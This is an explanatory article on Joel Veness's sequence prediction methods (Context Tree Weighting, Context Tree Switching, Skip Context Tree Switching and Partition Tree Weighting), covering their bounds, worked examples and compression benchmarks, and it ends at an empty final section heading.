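# Joel Veness's sequence prediction methods: Context Tree Switching, Partition Tree Weighting and their use in compressors and agents

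## Prediction, compression and Context Tree Weighting

Joel Veness is an Australian computer scientist who works on sequence prediction, the problem of giving good probabilities for the next symbol in a stream of data. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Joel Veness* page, he took his doctorate at the University of New South Wales, spent two years as a postdoc under Michael Bowling at the University of Alberta, and then moved to DeepMind. Much of his research starts from Context Tree Weighting, a 1995 compression method that efficiently averages over a vast number of simple predictors and has a guarantee that holds for every possible input. Veness and his co-authors, including Marcus Hutter and Kee Siong Ng, set out to relax the method's assumptions, which often fail for real data, while keeping its efficiency and guarantee. In *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic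 Bandits*, Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended one of the resulting methods from pure prediction to problems where an agent has to choose actions.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A predictor reads a sequence one symbol at a time and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. Multiply together the probabilities it gave to the symbols that actually came, and the result is the probability of the whole sequence, $\rho(x_{1:n})$. The code length follows directly:

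$$-\log_2 \rho(x_{1:n}) \text{ bits.}$$

If the predictor assigns a bit a probability of 50%, that bit adds exactly one bit to the code length. A bit assigned 99% adds about 0.014 bits and a bit assigned 1% adds 6.6, so confident mistakes lengthen the code far more than confident correct predictions do.

Arithmetic coding turns these fractional lengths into a file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in two, in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for a 0 and a 1. It keeps the part for the bit that occurred, then divides that part in the same way for the next bit. The final interval has width exactly $\rho(x_{1:n})$, and the encoder writes a binary fraction that identifies a point inside it. The decoder runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions and recovers each bit by checking which part contains the fraction. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*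 (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) shows that, assuming exact arithmetic, the entire file is always less than 2 bits longer than the code length. Nearly all the difficulty of compression therefore lies in the predictor.

The argument holds for any kind of predictor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), which Veness co-wrote, applies it to language models, whose usual training loss is the same quantity as the code length. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) relies on the same link, again with an overhead of 2 bits.

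Code length on its own is hard to judge, because some data are simply noisy. The papers therefore work with redundancy, the extra bits a predictor $\rho$ needs compared with a reference model $\mu$:

$$\log_2 \mu(x_{1:n}) - \log_2 \rho(x_{1:n}).$$

The reference can be the source that produced the data or the best model in some class, chosen in hindsight. The redundancy can be negative on a particular sequence if $\rho$ predicts that sequence better than the reference does.

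### The price of averaging

Suppose there are many candidate models and nobody knows which one suits the data. A Bayesian mixture gives each model $\rho$ a fixed prior weight $w_\rho$, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted average of their probabilities, $\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\rho w_\rho\, \rho(x_{1:n})$. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of its terms, which gives the bound that Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, take as their starting point:

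$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 w_\rho - \log_2 \rho(x_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } \rho \text{ in the class.}$$

So the mixture needs at most $-\log_2 w_\rho$ bits more than its best member. That is 1 bit for two equally weighted models and about 20 bits for a million. The bound does not depend on the length of the sequence or on any assumption about where the data came from.

The mixture learns from each symbol by raising or lowering each model's weight according to how well that model predicted it. Its next prediction is the average of the models' predictions under these updated (posterior) weights. The guarantee is only relative to the models in the class, so if they all predict badly, the mixture will too.

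This is a strong reason to use a large class, and the largest natural one contains every computable source. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over this class in 1964. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) uses as its ideal a version that gives each source $\mu$ weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. By the bound above, the mixture loses at most $K(\mu)$ bits to any computable source $\mu$, however long the data.

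*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity and the predictor's sum runs over infinitely many machines. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), which Veness co-wrote, trains neural networks on the output of universal Turing machines in the hope that they learn to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Context Tree Weighting instead computes an exact mixture over a much smaller class, trees of bounded depth. The 2010 paper used it as the predictor inside a learning agent.

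### Building Context Tree Weighting

The smallest building block handles a source with no memory, like a bent coin that lands on 1 with unknown probability $\theta$. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the KT estimator (for Krichevsky and Trofimov) predicts

$$P(\text{next bit} = 1) = \frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

This rule is a Bayesian mixture over all values of $\theta$, with a prior that puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Its redundancy is at most $\tfrac12 \log_2 n + 1$ bits relative to any coin, for any sequence of $n$ bits. The older Laplace rule adds 1 to each count instead of one half, and Willems and colleagues point out that no bound of this kind holds for it uniformly over $\theta$. A run of 1,000 zeros takes 5.8 bits to code with the KT estimator and almost 10 with the Laplace rule.

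In real data, the next bit often depends on the bits before it. A prediction suffix tree models this dependence by matching the most recent bits to one of its contexts, which can differ in length. Each context is a leaf of the tree and stores the probability that the next bit is a 1. In an example from Willems and colleagues, the contexts are 1, 10 and 00, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. If the last bit was a 1, the probability is 0.1 regardless of the earlier bits. If the last bit was a 0, the bit before it determines whether the context is 10 or 00, so after the string 1110 the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.3. When the stored probabilities are unknown, each leaf uses a KT estimator based only on the bits that followed its context. The probability of the data under the tree is then the product of the probabilities that the estimators assign to those bits.

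The tree itself is still unknown, so Context Tree Weighting averages over every tree up to a maximum depth $D$. The prior comes from a simple code that visits a tree's nodes starting from the root. It writes a 1 for each node that splits, a 0 for each leaf shallower than $D$, and nothing for a leaf at depth $D$, which cannot split. If $\Gamma_D(S)$ is the number of bits written for tree $S$, the tree's prior weight is $2^{-\Gamma_D(S)}$. These weights add up to 1. The three-context tree takes 5 bits when $D = 3$ and 3 bits when $D = 2$.

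Large trees therefore start with less weight. With a maximum depth of 4, the tree that ignores context adds 1 bit to the code length, and the full tree with 16 leaves adds 15. Willems and colleagues also calculate that equal weights would add 9.4 bits for each of the 677 trees of depth up to 4, and about 150 bits for even the simplest tree at a maximum depth of 8. Other priors are possible, and the R package *bacontrees* (2026) treats Context Tree Weighting as a special case within a wider family.

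A direct sum over all these trees is hopeless. A tree of depth up to $D$ is either a single leaf or a pair of trees of depth up to $D-1$, so each extra level squares the number of trees and adds one. The counts run 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and, at depth 5, 458,330. The trick is to make the choice locally. Build one full tree of depth $D$, with a KT estimator at every node $c$ for the bits $x^c$ that followed context $c$. Then work upwards from the deepest nodes, where the weighted probability $P^c$ is just the KT probability. At every other node, put half the weight on stopping there and half on splitting:

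$$P^c = \tfrac12\, \mathrm{KT}(x^c) + \tfrac12\, P^{0c} P^{1c}.$$

The value at the root equals the weighted sum over all trees. $P^{0c}$ and $P^{1c}$ are each weighted sums over subtrees, so expanding their product gives every pairing of a subtree on one side with a subtree on the other. Each factor of one half corresponds to one bit in the tree's description, so each tree gets the correct weight.

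A new bit affects only the nodes that match the current context, one at each depth from the root down. With a maximum depth of $D$, the algorithm visits $D+1$ nodes per bit. When $D = 5$, it updates the average over all 458,330 trees by visiting six nodes. Memory use grows at most in proportion to the length of the data.

### What the method guarantees

Let $S$ be any tree of depth at most $D$, with $|S|$ leaves and any probabilities stored in them. Willems and colleagues prove that the redundancy of Context Tree Weighting against that tree, on any sequence of $n$ bits, is less than

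$$\Gamma_D(S) + |S|\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{|S|}\right) + 2,$$

where $\gamma(k) = \tfrac12\log_2 k + 1$ for $k \ge 1$ and $\gamma(k) = k$ below that.

The term $\Gamma_D(S)$ is the extra code length from not knowing which tree is best, and it comes from substituting the tree's prior weight into the mixture bound. The middle term is the extra code length from not knowing the probabilities in the leaves. Each leaf adds its own KT redundancy, and the total is greatest when the data fall evenly among the leaves. Arithmetic coding adds the final 2 bits.

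For the three-context tree with $D = 3$, the total stays under 25 bits on a sequence of 3,000 bits and under 40 bits on one of 3 million. The per-bit overhead quickly becomes negligible, and its growth matches a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984. A compressor could instead read the file twice, first to find the best tree and then to code the data with it. Storing the tree's description would take the same $\Gamma_D(S)$ bits, so Context Tree Weighting does at least as well in a single pass.

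The bound can be quite loose on short data. In the 1995 paper's seven-bit example, 0110100, the true source assigns the sequence probability 0.00595 and Context Tree Weighting assigns it 95/32768. The difference in code length is about 1 bit, while the theorem allows 9.8 bits, excluding the overhead of arithmetic coding.

### A worked example

At depth 1 there are only two trees, one that ignores context and one that splits on the previous bit. In this example, the data is 010101 and the bit before it is a 1.

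The tree without context has a single KT estimator, which predicts alternating data poorly. Whenever there have been more zeros than ones, it gives 0 the higher probability, but the next bit is 1. It assigns the six bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2 and 5/12, which multiply to 5/1024. The other tree uses one estimator for the bits after a 1, which are 000, and another for the bits after a 0, which are 111. Each estimator assigns its three bits a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16, and the product is 25/256.

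| Predictor | Probability of 010101 | Code length |
|---|---|---|
| Single KT estimator | 5/1024 | 7.68 bits |
| Split on the previous bit | 25/256 | 3.36 bits |
| Context Tree Weighting (half of each) | 105/2048 | 4.29 bits |

The single estimator uses more bits than storing the six bits uncompressed. The mixture uses 0.93 bits more than the better tree, just within the bound of 1 bit. After these six bits, splitting by context has 100/105 of the posterior weight, or about 95%, and the mixture assigns probability 6/7 to the next bit being 0.

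Papers on these methods often use the Calgary Corpus, an old standard set of files for comparing compressors, for tests on real data. Scores are in bits per byte, so an uncompressed file scores 8 and lower is better. In the 2011 tests by Veness and colleagues on 18 of the files, plain Context Tree Weighting with a depth of 48 bits (six bytes) compressed book1 to 2.31, pic to 0.90 and geo only to 5.01.

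### Where the method falls short

The guarantee compares Context Tree Weighting with a single tree used for the whole sequence, but the best tree may change partway through. Veness and colleagues describe a large tree that predicts well once it has enough data. Before then, a smaller tree is more accurate because it has fewer probabilities to learn. The large tree therefore assigns a lower probability to the early data, and the mixture gives more weight to the small tree until the large tree's better predictions make up the difference. A predictor that changed trees at the right moment would predict better than either tree alone. This is the idea behind switching, which averages over sequences of models.

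Another restriction is that a prediction suffix tree has to split on context bits in order, starting with the most recent. If only the fifth bit back matters, the tree still has to branch on the four more recent bits first, and it ends up with 32 leaves where two would do. On 32,000 bits of data, the parameter term of the bound is then about 191 bits, compared with 16 for a model that could split directly on the fifth bit.

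Finally, a KT estimator gives equal weight to all past symbols, however old. After 1,000 zeros followed by 100 ones, it still gives the next 1 a probability of only 9%, although the source may have changed permanently. In *Partition Tree Weighting*, Veness, White and colleagues (2012) call such data a fundamental problem for compression, since many real sources drift or change suddenly. Practical versions of Context Tree Weighting reduce the problem by occasionally halving the counts, but the 1995 bound does not cover this change.

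## Context Tree Switching and skipping irrelevant context

Veness and his co-authors relaxed the single-tree assumption first. Suppose a small tree, which learns faster, needs 40 fewer bits than a large tree to encode the first 1,000 bits of data, but the large tree needs 300 fewer than the small one for the next 9,000. A Bayesian mixture of the two follows the small tree at first, but over all 10,000 bits it needs about 1 bit more than the large tree alone, so it keeps none of the early 40-bit saving.

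### Averaging over sequences of models

A switching predictor averages over sequences of models instead, with one model named for each bit. The prior picks the first of $N$ models at random. Before each later bit $t$ it changes to a different model with probability $1/t$, choosing evenly among the others, and otherwise stays put:

$$w(i_{1:n}) = \frac1N \prod_{t=2}^{n} \begin{cases} 1 - \frac1t & \text{if } i_t = i_{t-1} \\[2pt] \frac{1}{t\,(N-1)} & \text{if } i_t \neq i_{t-1}. \end{cases}$$

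The mixture bound applies to these sequences just as it does to single models. Veness and colleagues show that the predictor needs at most

$$(m+1)\,(\log_2 N + \log_2 n)$$

bits more than any sequence with $m$ switches. For two models and 1,024 bits of data, that is 11 bits with no switch and 22 bits with one. Plain weighting adds 1 bit, but only relative to the best single model.

Earlier switches add fewer bits, which the bound does not show. With two models, a single switch at bit $s$ adds exactly $1 + \log_2 n + \log_2(s-1)$ bits. Over 1,024 bits, a switch at bit 33 adds 16 bits and one at bit 513 adds 20. In the example of the two trees, switching after 1,000 of the 10,000 bits adds about 24 bits and saves 40. The switching predictor therefore uses about 16 fewer bits than the large tree, whereas weighting used 1 more.

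The falling switch rate also reduces the overhead when no switch is needed. Staying with one of two models for $2^{20}$ bits would add about 15,200 bits to the code length at a constant rate of 1%, but adds only 21 at a rate of $1/t$.

There are $N^n$ sequences, far too many to sum directly. But the chance of a switch depends only on the time and the current model, so the algorithm can merge all sequences that end in the same model and keep one weight for each. With two models that gave the latest bit probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the update is

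$$r = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2, \qquad w_j \leftarrow \alpha\, r + (1 - 2\alpha)\, w_j\, p_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the switching rate for the next bit and $r$ is the probability of all the data so far. Each bit takes work proportional to the number of models.

Most of this came from earlier work in several research communities, which Veness and colleagues credit. In 1998, Paul Volf and Frans Willems published a Switching Method for compression, and Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published Fixed-Share, an algorithm for tracking whichever expert is currently best. The setup above most closely follows the Switch Distribution, which Tim van Erven, Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij (2007) designed for choosing between statistical models. The Switching Method's time and memory per symbol grew with the length of the data, and the merged weights remove that growth.

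Volf had discussed switching inside a context tree in an appendix to his 2002 doctoral thesis, but mostly to set out the difficulties. No one had yet built a version that could compete with Context Tree Weighting.

### Switching at every node

At each node, Context Tree Weighting puts half the weight on stopping and half on splitting. Context Tree Switching, which Veness and colleagues presented at the 2012 Data Compression Conference, treats stopping and splitting as two models and switches between them. A node can predict from its own counts for a while and later switch to its children's predictions. Because each node can switch at a different time, the root averages over sequences of whole trees.

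Each node $c$ stores a weight $k_c$ for stopping and a weight $s_c$ for splitting, both starting at ½. When a bit arrives, let $p$ be the probability that the node's KT estimator gave it and $z$ the probability from the child that matches the context. Working from the deepest matching node up to the root, the algorithm computes

$$P^c \leftarrow k_c\, p + s_c\, z,$$
$$k_c \leftarrow \alpha P^c + (1-2\alpha)\, k_c\, p, \qquad s_c \leftarrow \alpha P^c + (1-2\alpha)\, s_c\, z.$$

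Context Tree Switching reduces exactly to Context Tree Weighting when $\alpha$ is zero. Both methods visit $D+1$ nodes per bit, and their time and memory grow at the same rates.

When one tree is best throughout, the ability to switch doesn't help and can add bits. On 010101, the earlier worked example for Context Tree Weighting, switching at depth 1 needs 4.84 bits, compared with 4.29 for weighting.

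Veness and colleagues set the rate at each node to $\alpha = 1/t$, where $t$ counts all the bits in the sequence, including those that never reach the node. They had also tried the more natural choice, 1 divided by the number of visits to the node, but it compressed poorly and they could not prove a competitive bound for it.

The proof uses the fact that each bit passes through only one node at each depth. With the shared clock, never switching at any node of a given depth therefore adds at most $\log_2 n$ bits in total to the code length, however many nodes there are at that depth. With separate clocks, every node adds its own logarithm. For a full tree of depth 10 and $2^{20}$ bits spread evenly over its contexts, separate clocks would add about 22,500 bits, while the shared clock adds at most 220.

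Against any fixed tree $S$ of depth $d(S)$, the redundancy of Context Tree Switching is at most

$$\Gamma_D(S) + [d(S)+1]\log_2 n + |S|\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{|S|}\right) + 2.$$

The second term is the only difference from the bound for Context Tree Weighting. Its 220 bits are small compared with the other terms for the full tree of depth 10, which come to about 8,200 bits. For a sparse tree of the same depth, with only 11 leaves, the other terms come to about 125 bits, so the second term is by far the largest. Even then, it is less than 28 bytes for a file of $2^{20}$ bits (128 kilobytes).

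Veness and colleagues respond that the looser bound is justified because the method covers a much larger class of models, which should help whenever no single tree generated the data. That is plausible, but the theorem compares the method only with fixed trees. It therefore shows that switching does little harm, while the evidence that switching helps comes from experiments.

### What switching gained on real files

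The cleanest test compared the basic versions of Context Tree Switching and Context Tree Weighting, both with a depth of 48 bits and plain KT estimators. Switching compressed 14 of the 18 Calgary files better than weighting did, and 4 worse. The biggest gain was about 7%, on trans (2.09 to 1.95 bits per byte), and the biggest loss was 1.5%, on obj1 (4.63 to 4.70). The unweighted average over the files improved by about 1%.

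Veness and colleagues also tuned their method for a comparison with the best compressors of the day. Averaged by file size, the results were:

| Compressor | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| PPM* | 2.09 |
| Context Tree Weighting, tuned | 1.99 |
| PPMZ | 1.93 |
| Context Tree Switching, tuned | 1.93 |
| DEPLUMP | 1.89 |

PPM* and PPMZ belong to the Prediction by Partial Matching family, which predicts each symbol from earlier occurrences of the same recent context. DEPLUMP is a later compressor built on a Bayesian model of sequences.

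Switching explains only part of the drop from 1.99 to 1.93, because the two tuned programs also differed in other ways. The tuned version of Context Tree Switching used the previous 160 bits as context. It multiplied its counts by 0.98 at every update to give old data less influence, and it started each node with a weight of 0.925 on splitting and 0.075 on stopping. The tuned Context Tree Weighting program came from that method's inventors and had its own refinements, including a different estimator and occasional halving of the counts.

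A later paper helps to separate the effects. Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie (2014), in *Skip Context Tree Switching*, list scores for Context Tree Switching at depth 48 that are far too low for the basic version and evidently come from a tuned one. Both papers cover the same 14 files, which allows a comparison in steps:

| Version | book1 | geo | obj1 | trans | Mean of 14 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
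| Basic weighting, depth 48 | 2.31 | 5.01 | 4.63 | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Basic switching, depth 48 | 2.32 | 5.05 | 4.70 | 1.95 | 2.69 |
| Tuned weighting, depth 48 | 2.18 | 4.53 | 3.72 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Tuned switching, depth 48 | 2.20 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 1.39 | 2.19 |
| Tuned switching, depth 160 | 2.18 | 4.17 | 3.64 | 1.31 | 2.16 |

Tuning contributed far more to the gain than switching did. Among the tuned versions, nearly half of the remaining gain came from the greater depth, and more than half of the rest came from a single file, geo. The theorem also doesn't cover the fading counts. Veness and colleagues suggested replacing the KT estimator with a base model designed for changing sources, and Partition Tree Weighting later provided one.

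### Letting the tree skip

Switching does not change the order of the context, so the tree must still split on irrelevant recent bits before it reaches a relevant older one. If there are $m$ such irrelevant bits, the tree divides its data among $2^m$ bins for each value of the relevant bit, and a separate estimator has to learn the same probability in every bin.

Real files often have this structure. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of an alphabetical list of six-letter words with no separators. The best clue to a word's first letter is the first letter of the previous word, but five less useful letters lie in between. In 1996, Willems and colleagues proposed an algorithm that averages over every possible ordering of the context, but its computation per symbol grows as $2^D$.

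Skip Context Tree Switching takes a middle course by allowing wildcards. The context B?Y matches BAY, BOY and BUY, and pools their data. A limit $K$ sets how many separate runs of wildcards a context may contain, so 0??1?0 needs $K = 2$. The options at each node are to stop, to split on the next symbol, or to skip one or more symbols before splitting. The same switching rule combines them, and $K = 0$ gives ordinary Context Tree Switching.

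A new node gives half its weight to stopping and a quarter to an ordinary split with no jump, and divides most of the remainder among the possible jumps. Each ordinary split therefore adds 2 bits to the tree's description instead of 1, which makes the description longer when no jump is useful. With a maximum depth of 48, a jump from the root adds about 7.6 bits, a small number compared with the bits lost by learning the same probability many times. The switching term also shrinks, because it counts only the symbols the tree uses. For a tree that splits only on the fifth bit back, the term is $2\log_2 n$, compared with $6\log_2 n$ for an ordinary tree that reaches that bit.

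The larger drawback is that the work per symbol grows as $D^{2K+1}$, because the algorithm has to update every wildcard context that matches the recent past. At depth 48, allowing one jump raises the number of matching contexts from 49 to 18,473.

On the Calgary Corpus, with a depth of 48 and $K = 1$, skipping improved compression almost only on structured binary files. Geo dropped from 4.18 to 3.60 bits per byte, obj1 from 3.66 to 3.40 and obj2 from 2.36 to 2.19. Scores for the text files book1 and news did not change. Skipping also helped without switching. Adding it to basic Context Tree Weighting lowered geo from 5.01 to 3.91, below the score of tuned Context Tree Switching, so the order of the context mattered more for that kind of file than all the earlier tuning.

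The unweighted mean over the 14 files was 2.10, just ahead of DEPLUMP at 2.12, though DEPLUMP remained slightly better on text. The scores above are weighted by file size, so they cannot be compared with this mean.

In a second experiment, Bellemare and colleagues used the method to predict the screens of Atari 2600 games. They cut each screen into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each block as one symbol. The 11 context variables were the earlier contents of neighbouring blocks and the player's last action. Because there are so many possible blocks, they replaced the KT estimator with one suited to large alphabets of which only a few symbols ever appear. In Pong, a predictor that can skip variables can ignore the player's action and the blocks to either side when it predicts the opponent's paddle.

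The experiment consisted of 10 trials per game, each with 100,000 steps of random actions. Code length per frame was measured over the last 4,500 steps. Allowing one jump shortened the code by 9.0% on average. The largest gain was 36%, on Freeway. Only Elevator Action had a loss, of 2%, which was not statistically significant. The paper gives the number of games as 54 in one place and 55 in another.

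Allowing a second jump improved predictions significantly on 18 games, by up to a further 21.7%, but made them somewhat worse on games that did not need it. With one jump, the program handled 136 frames a second, a little over twice the console's speed. Random play shows only part of each game, but a gain on all but one of more than 50 games is unlikely to be due to chance. These gains also suggest why the method suited images better than text. Neighbouring parts of a screen have no natural reading order, whereas in prose the latest letters are usually the most informative.

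### Networks that learn to do the same job

*Learning Universal Predictors*, a January 2024 paper by Veness and a team at Google DeepMind, includes an experiment in which neural networks had to learn what Context Tree Weighting computes. The team drew random prediction suffix trees, generated 256 bits from each, and trained networks to predict the next bit. They used Context Tree Weighting as the standard for comparison because it is the best possible predictor on average for such data.

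The largest Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) matched Context Tree Weighting on 6,000 new sequences. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, came close. Smaller networks did worse. On sequences lengthened to 1,024 bits, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best among the networks. Context Tree Weighting isn't limited by sequence length and needs no training, whereas each network was trained on 64 million sequences.

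How much should a match on average reassure anyone? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give a precise answer. Suppose a trained network's expected code length is within $\eta$ bits of an exact Bayesian mixture's, averaged over all the sources in the prior. Then its expected redundancy on a particular source with prior weight $w$ can still reach the order of

$$\log_2 \frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w}.$$

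The bound for the exact mixture has only the first term. For a source with weight $2^{-20}$ and a gap of 0.01 bits, the mixture loses at most 20 bits, while the bound for the network is about 16,600 bits.

The proof that the second term is unavoidable alters the predictor only after an opening string to which the mixture assigns very low probability. This hardly changes the average, but a source that always produces that string always meets the altered predictions. Averaged over the prior, the excess squared prediction error is only of order $\eta$. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence about typical trees but weak evidence about rare ones, for which Context Tree Weighting keeps its guarantee.

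### Where such compressors stand now

Neural methods lead by a wide margin when programs are ranked only by compressed size. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of one gigabyte of Wikipedia plus the size of the decompressor. These are some of the entries as of March 2026. The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Program | Type | Size | Compression time |
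|---|---|---|---|
| nncp | Transformer trained during compression | 107.3 MB | 2.8 days |
| cmix | Many predictors mixed by neural networks | 108.2 MB | 7.2 days |
| ppmd | Prediction by Partial Matching | 184.0 MB | 15 minutes |
| CTW 0.1 | Context Tree Weighting | 212.0 MB | 5.3 hours |
| gzip | Repeated strings | 322.6 MB | 1.7 minutes |

By September 2026, Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) reported in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* that a relative of cmix was the new leader, at about 97 MB. Context Tree Weighting is in 96th place. Competition from neural methods can only partly explain that rank, because ppmd, another classical method, compresses to a smaller size and runs faster. The Context Tree Weighting entry used only 144 MB of memory, though. The list has no entry for Context Tree Switching.

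Neural compressors also lead on data other than text. Kim and Belyaev (2026), in *Lossless Compression via Chained Lightweight Neural Predictors with Information Inheritance*, tested files of text, images, sound, telescope data and DNA. On the eight smaller files, their neural compressor averaged 3.32 bits per byte, compared with 4.69 for gzip and 3.83 for 7z, the best classical program in the test. However, 7z beat it on one of the two DNA files (1.69 against 1.76), and the test left out strong classical predictors such as the Partial Matching family. The neural compressor is also still slow. Its faster setting, which averaged 3.42 bits per byte, encoded 43 to 244 kilobytes a second on a consumer graphics card.

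A large pretrained network does not always compress text better than traditional methods. Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, tested a language model with one billion parameters on text in eight languages. It compressed worse than lzma and Partial Matching on every dataset, and took about 12 hours per 100 MB. To save time, they recorded only each correct token's rank in the model's predictions and compressed those ranks with an ordinary program. This put the model at a disadvantage because it discards the probabilities that arithmetic coding would use.

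In a more telling test, they replaced every English letter in a Wikipedia file with a different one, which kept the statistical pattern intact but made the words meaningless. The classical programs compressed the file as well as before, while the model's output more than doubled in size. A context tree starts with no knowledge of English, so it doesn't depend on the words having meaning.

Practical limits can also change the ranking. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026) evaluated 117 compressors in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*. They limited memory to 8 GB and the decompressor to 1 MB, which rules out including a large pretrained network. Fast programs scored best when speed counted, and programs with heavier statistical models produced the smallest files. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain that recent papers on compression with language models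 omit running times. They built a cost model to estimate when the storage savings would pay for the computation.

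## Partition Tree Weighting and the Forget-me-not Process

Context Tree Switching can change which nodes it predicts from, but the KT estimators inside the nodes keep all their old counts. If the source changes, those counts all become outdated at once. Researchers usually model such data as a piecewise stationary source, whose statistics stay fixed for a stretch of time (a segment) and then change abruptly. A predictor could restart its base model at the start of each segment, but it has to infer the change points from the data.

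### Letting old counts fade

The remedy that needs the least computation is to forget gradually. In *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting*, O'Neill, Hutter and colleagues (2012) multiplied both counts in each KT estimator by $1-\gamma$ after every update, which takes no extra memory and almost no extra time. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the estimated probability of another 1 after 1,000 zeros followed by 100 ones rises from 9% to 63%.

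But a forgetful estimator never converges, even when the source is steady. O'Neill and colleagues calculate that an estimator using only the last $k$ bits has an expected overhead of order $1/k$ on every bit. Over a file of $n$ bits, the total overhead grows in proportion to $n$, while the redundancy of the KT estimator grows only as $\tfrac12\log_2 n$. They therefore also tried rates that fall as a node collects data. The best was $\gamma = 0.1\,k^{-0.33}$ after $k$ visits to the node, which starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.01 after about 1,000 visits.

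This version compressed 14 of the 18 Calgary files slightly worse than standard Context Tree Weighting did, but when all 18 were joined into one file, it saved 67.4% of the space, compared with 66.1% for the standard method. The evidence is clearer on another benchmark, where the standard method compressed every individual file better but saved less space on the joined file, 86.8% compared with 87.5%. The gain there must have come from adapting where one file ends and the next begins. Some individual files also change as they go along, such as an alphabetical word list, on which fading counts raised the saving from 65.2% to 76.7%.

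### Averaging over the change points

A Bayesian mixture can instead average over every partition of time into segments. There are $2^{n-1}$ partitions of $n$ steps, but the next prediction depends only on when the current segment began. An algorithm can therefore merge all partitions that agree on that start and keep one estimator for each possible start. Willems introduced this kind of averaging in *Coding for a binary independent piecewise-identically-distributed source* (1996), with two ways to weight the partitions. One adds about $\log_2 n$ bits for each change, which matches a known lower bound.

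The number of possible starts grows with every bit, so the total work grows as $n^2$. A sequence of $2^{20}$ bits takes about 550 billion estimator updates.

Some methods reduce computation by averaging over fewer partitions. Willems and Krom (1997), in *Live-and-die coding for binary piecewise I.I.D. sources*, keep only about $\log_2 t$ candidates at time $t$, which reduces the total computation to order $n \log n$. György, Linder and Lugosi (2011), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, developed a family of methods with a parameter that trades computation for accuracy. Fixed-Share and its relatives are faster still, but they choose among a fixed list of predictors, whereas here each new segment needs a fresh base model.

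### Halving time

Partition Tree Weighting, which Veness and colleagues presented at the 2013 Data Compression Conference, belongs to the same family of cheaper methods. Its new ingredient is the prior. It takes the tree prior from Context Tree Weighting and applies it to time instead of context. Either a stretch of $2^d$ steps is a single segment, or it divides exactly in the middle and each half faces the same choice. For a base model $\rho$ and $k = 2^{d-1}$, the recursion is

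$$\mathrm{PTW}_d(x_{1:n}) = \tfrac12\,\rho(x_{1:n}) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{1:k})\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{k+1:n}).$$

The number of partitions the method averages over follows the same sequence as the number of context trees. At depth 5, it averages over 458,330 of the roughly 2.1 billion possible partitions of 32 steps.

At any moment, exactly one segment at each depth is still open, so each new symbol updates $d+1$ base models. A closed segment never reopens, so the algorithm discards its base model and keeps only the segment's weighted probability until the other half of the parent segment is finished. Context Tree Weighting cannot do this, because an old context may recur at any time. Processing $n$ symbols therefore takes time of order $n \log n$ and memory of order only $\log n$. For $2^{20}$ bits, the algorithm runs 21 base models at once.

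After 1,000 zeros and 100 ones, Partition Tree Weighting with KT base models assigns a probability of about 99% to the next bit being 1. Nearly all the posterior weight is on partitions that start a new segment at bit 1,025, and the estimator for that segment has processed only ones.

The length of the data need not be known in advance, because the tree can grow by one level each time the data double. Each doubling adds at most 0.58 bits. The base model can be any predictor, including one for actions and rewards. In 2025, Veness and colleagues built a bandit algorithm this way.

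### Five partitions of four bits

With four time steps ($d = 2$) there are five allowed partitions. The undivided one has a prior weight of 1/2 and the others 1/8 each. For the data 0011, with a KT estimator restarted in every segment, the calculation is:

| Segments | Prior weight | Probability of 0011 | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 1/2 | 3/128 | 19% |
| 00, 11 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 29% |
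| 0, 0, 11 | 1/8 | 3/32 | 19% |
| 00, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 3/32 | 19% |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 13% |

The weighted sum is 31/512, a code length of 4.05 bits. A single KT estimator assigns the data a probability of 3/128, or 5.42 bits. The recursion gives the same total more quickly. Each half has a weighted probability of 5/16, so the sum is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac{3}{128} + \tfrac12 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{16}\right)^2 = \tfrac{31}{512}$.

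The advantage comes from the last two bits. After 00, the single estimator assigns a probability of 17% to a 1, while Partition Tree Weighting assigns 32% because the midpoint is a likely place for a change. After 001, the probabilities of another 1 are 38% and 55%. "No change" still has 19% of the posterior weight after all four bits, since four bits are not much evidence.

### What the fixed midpoints cost

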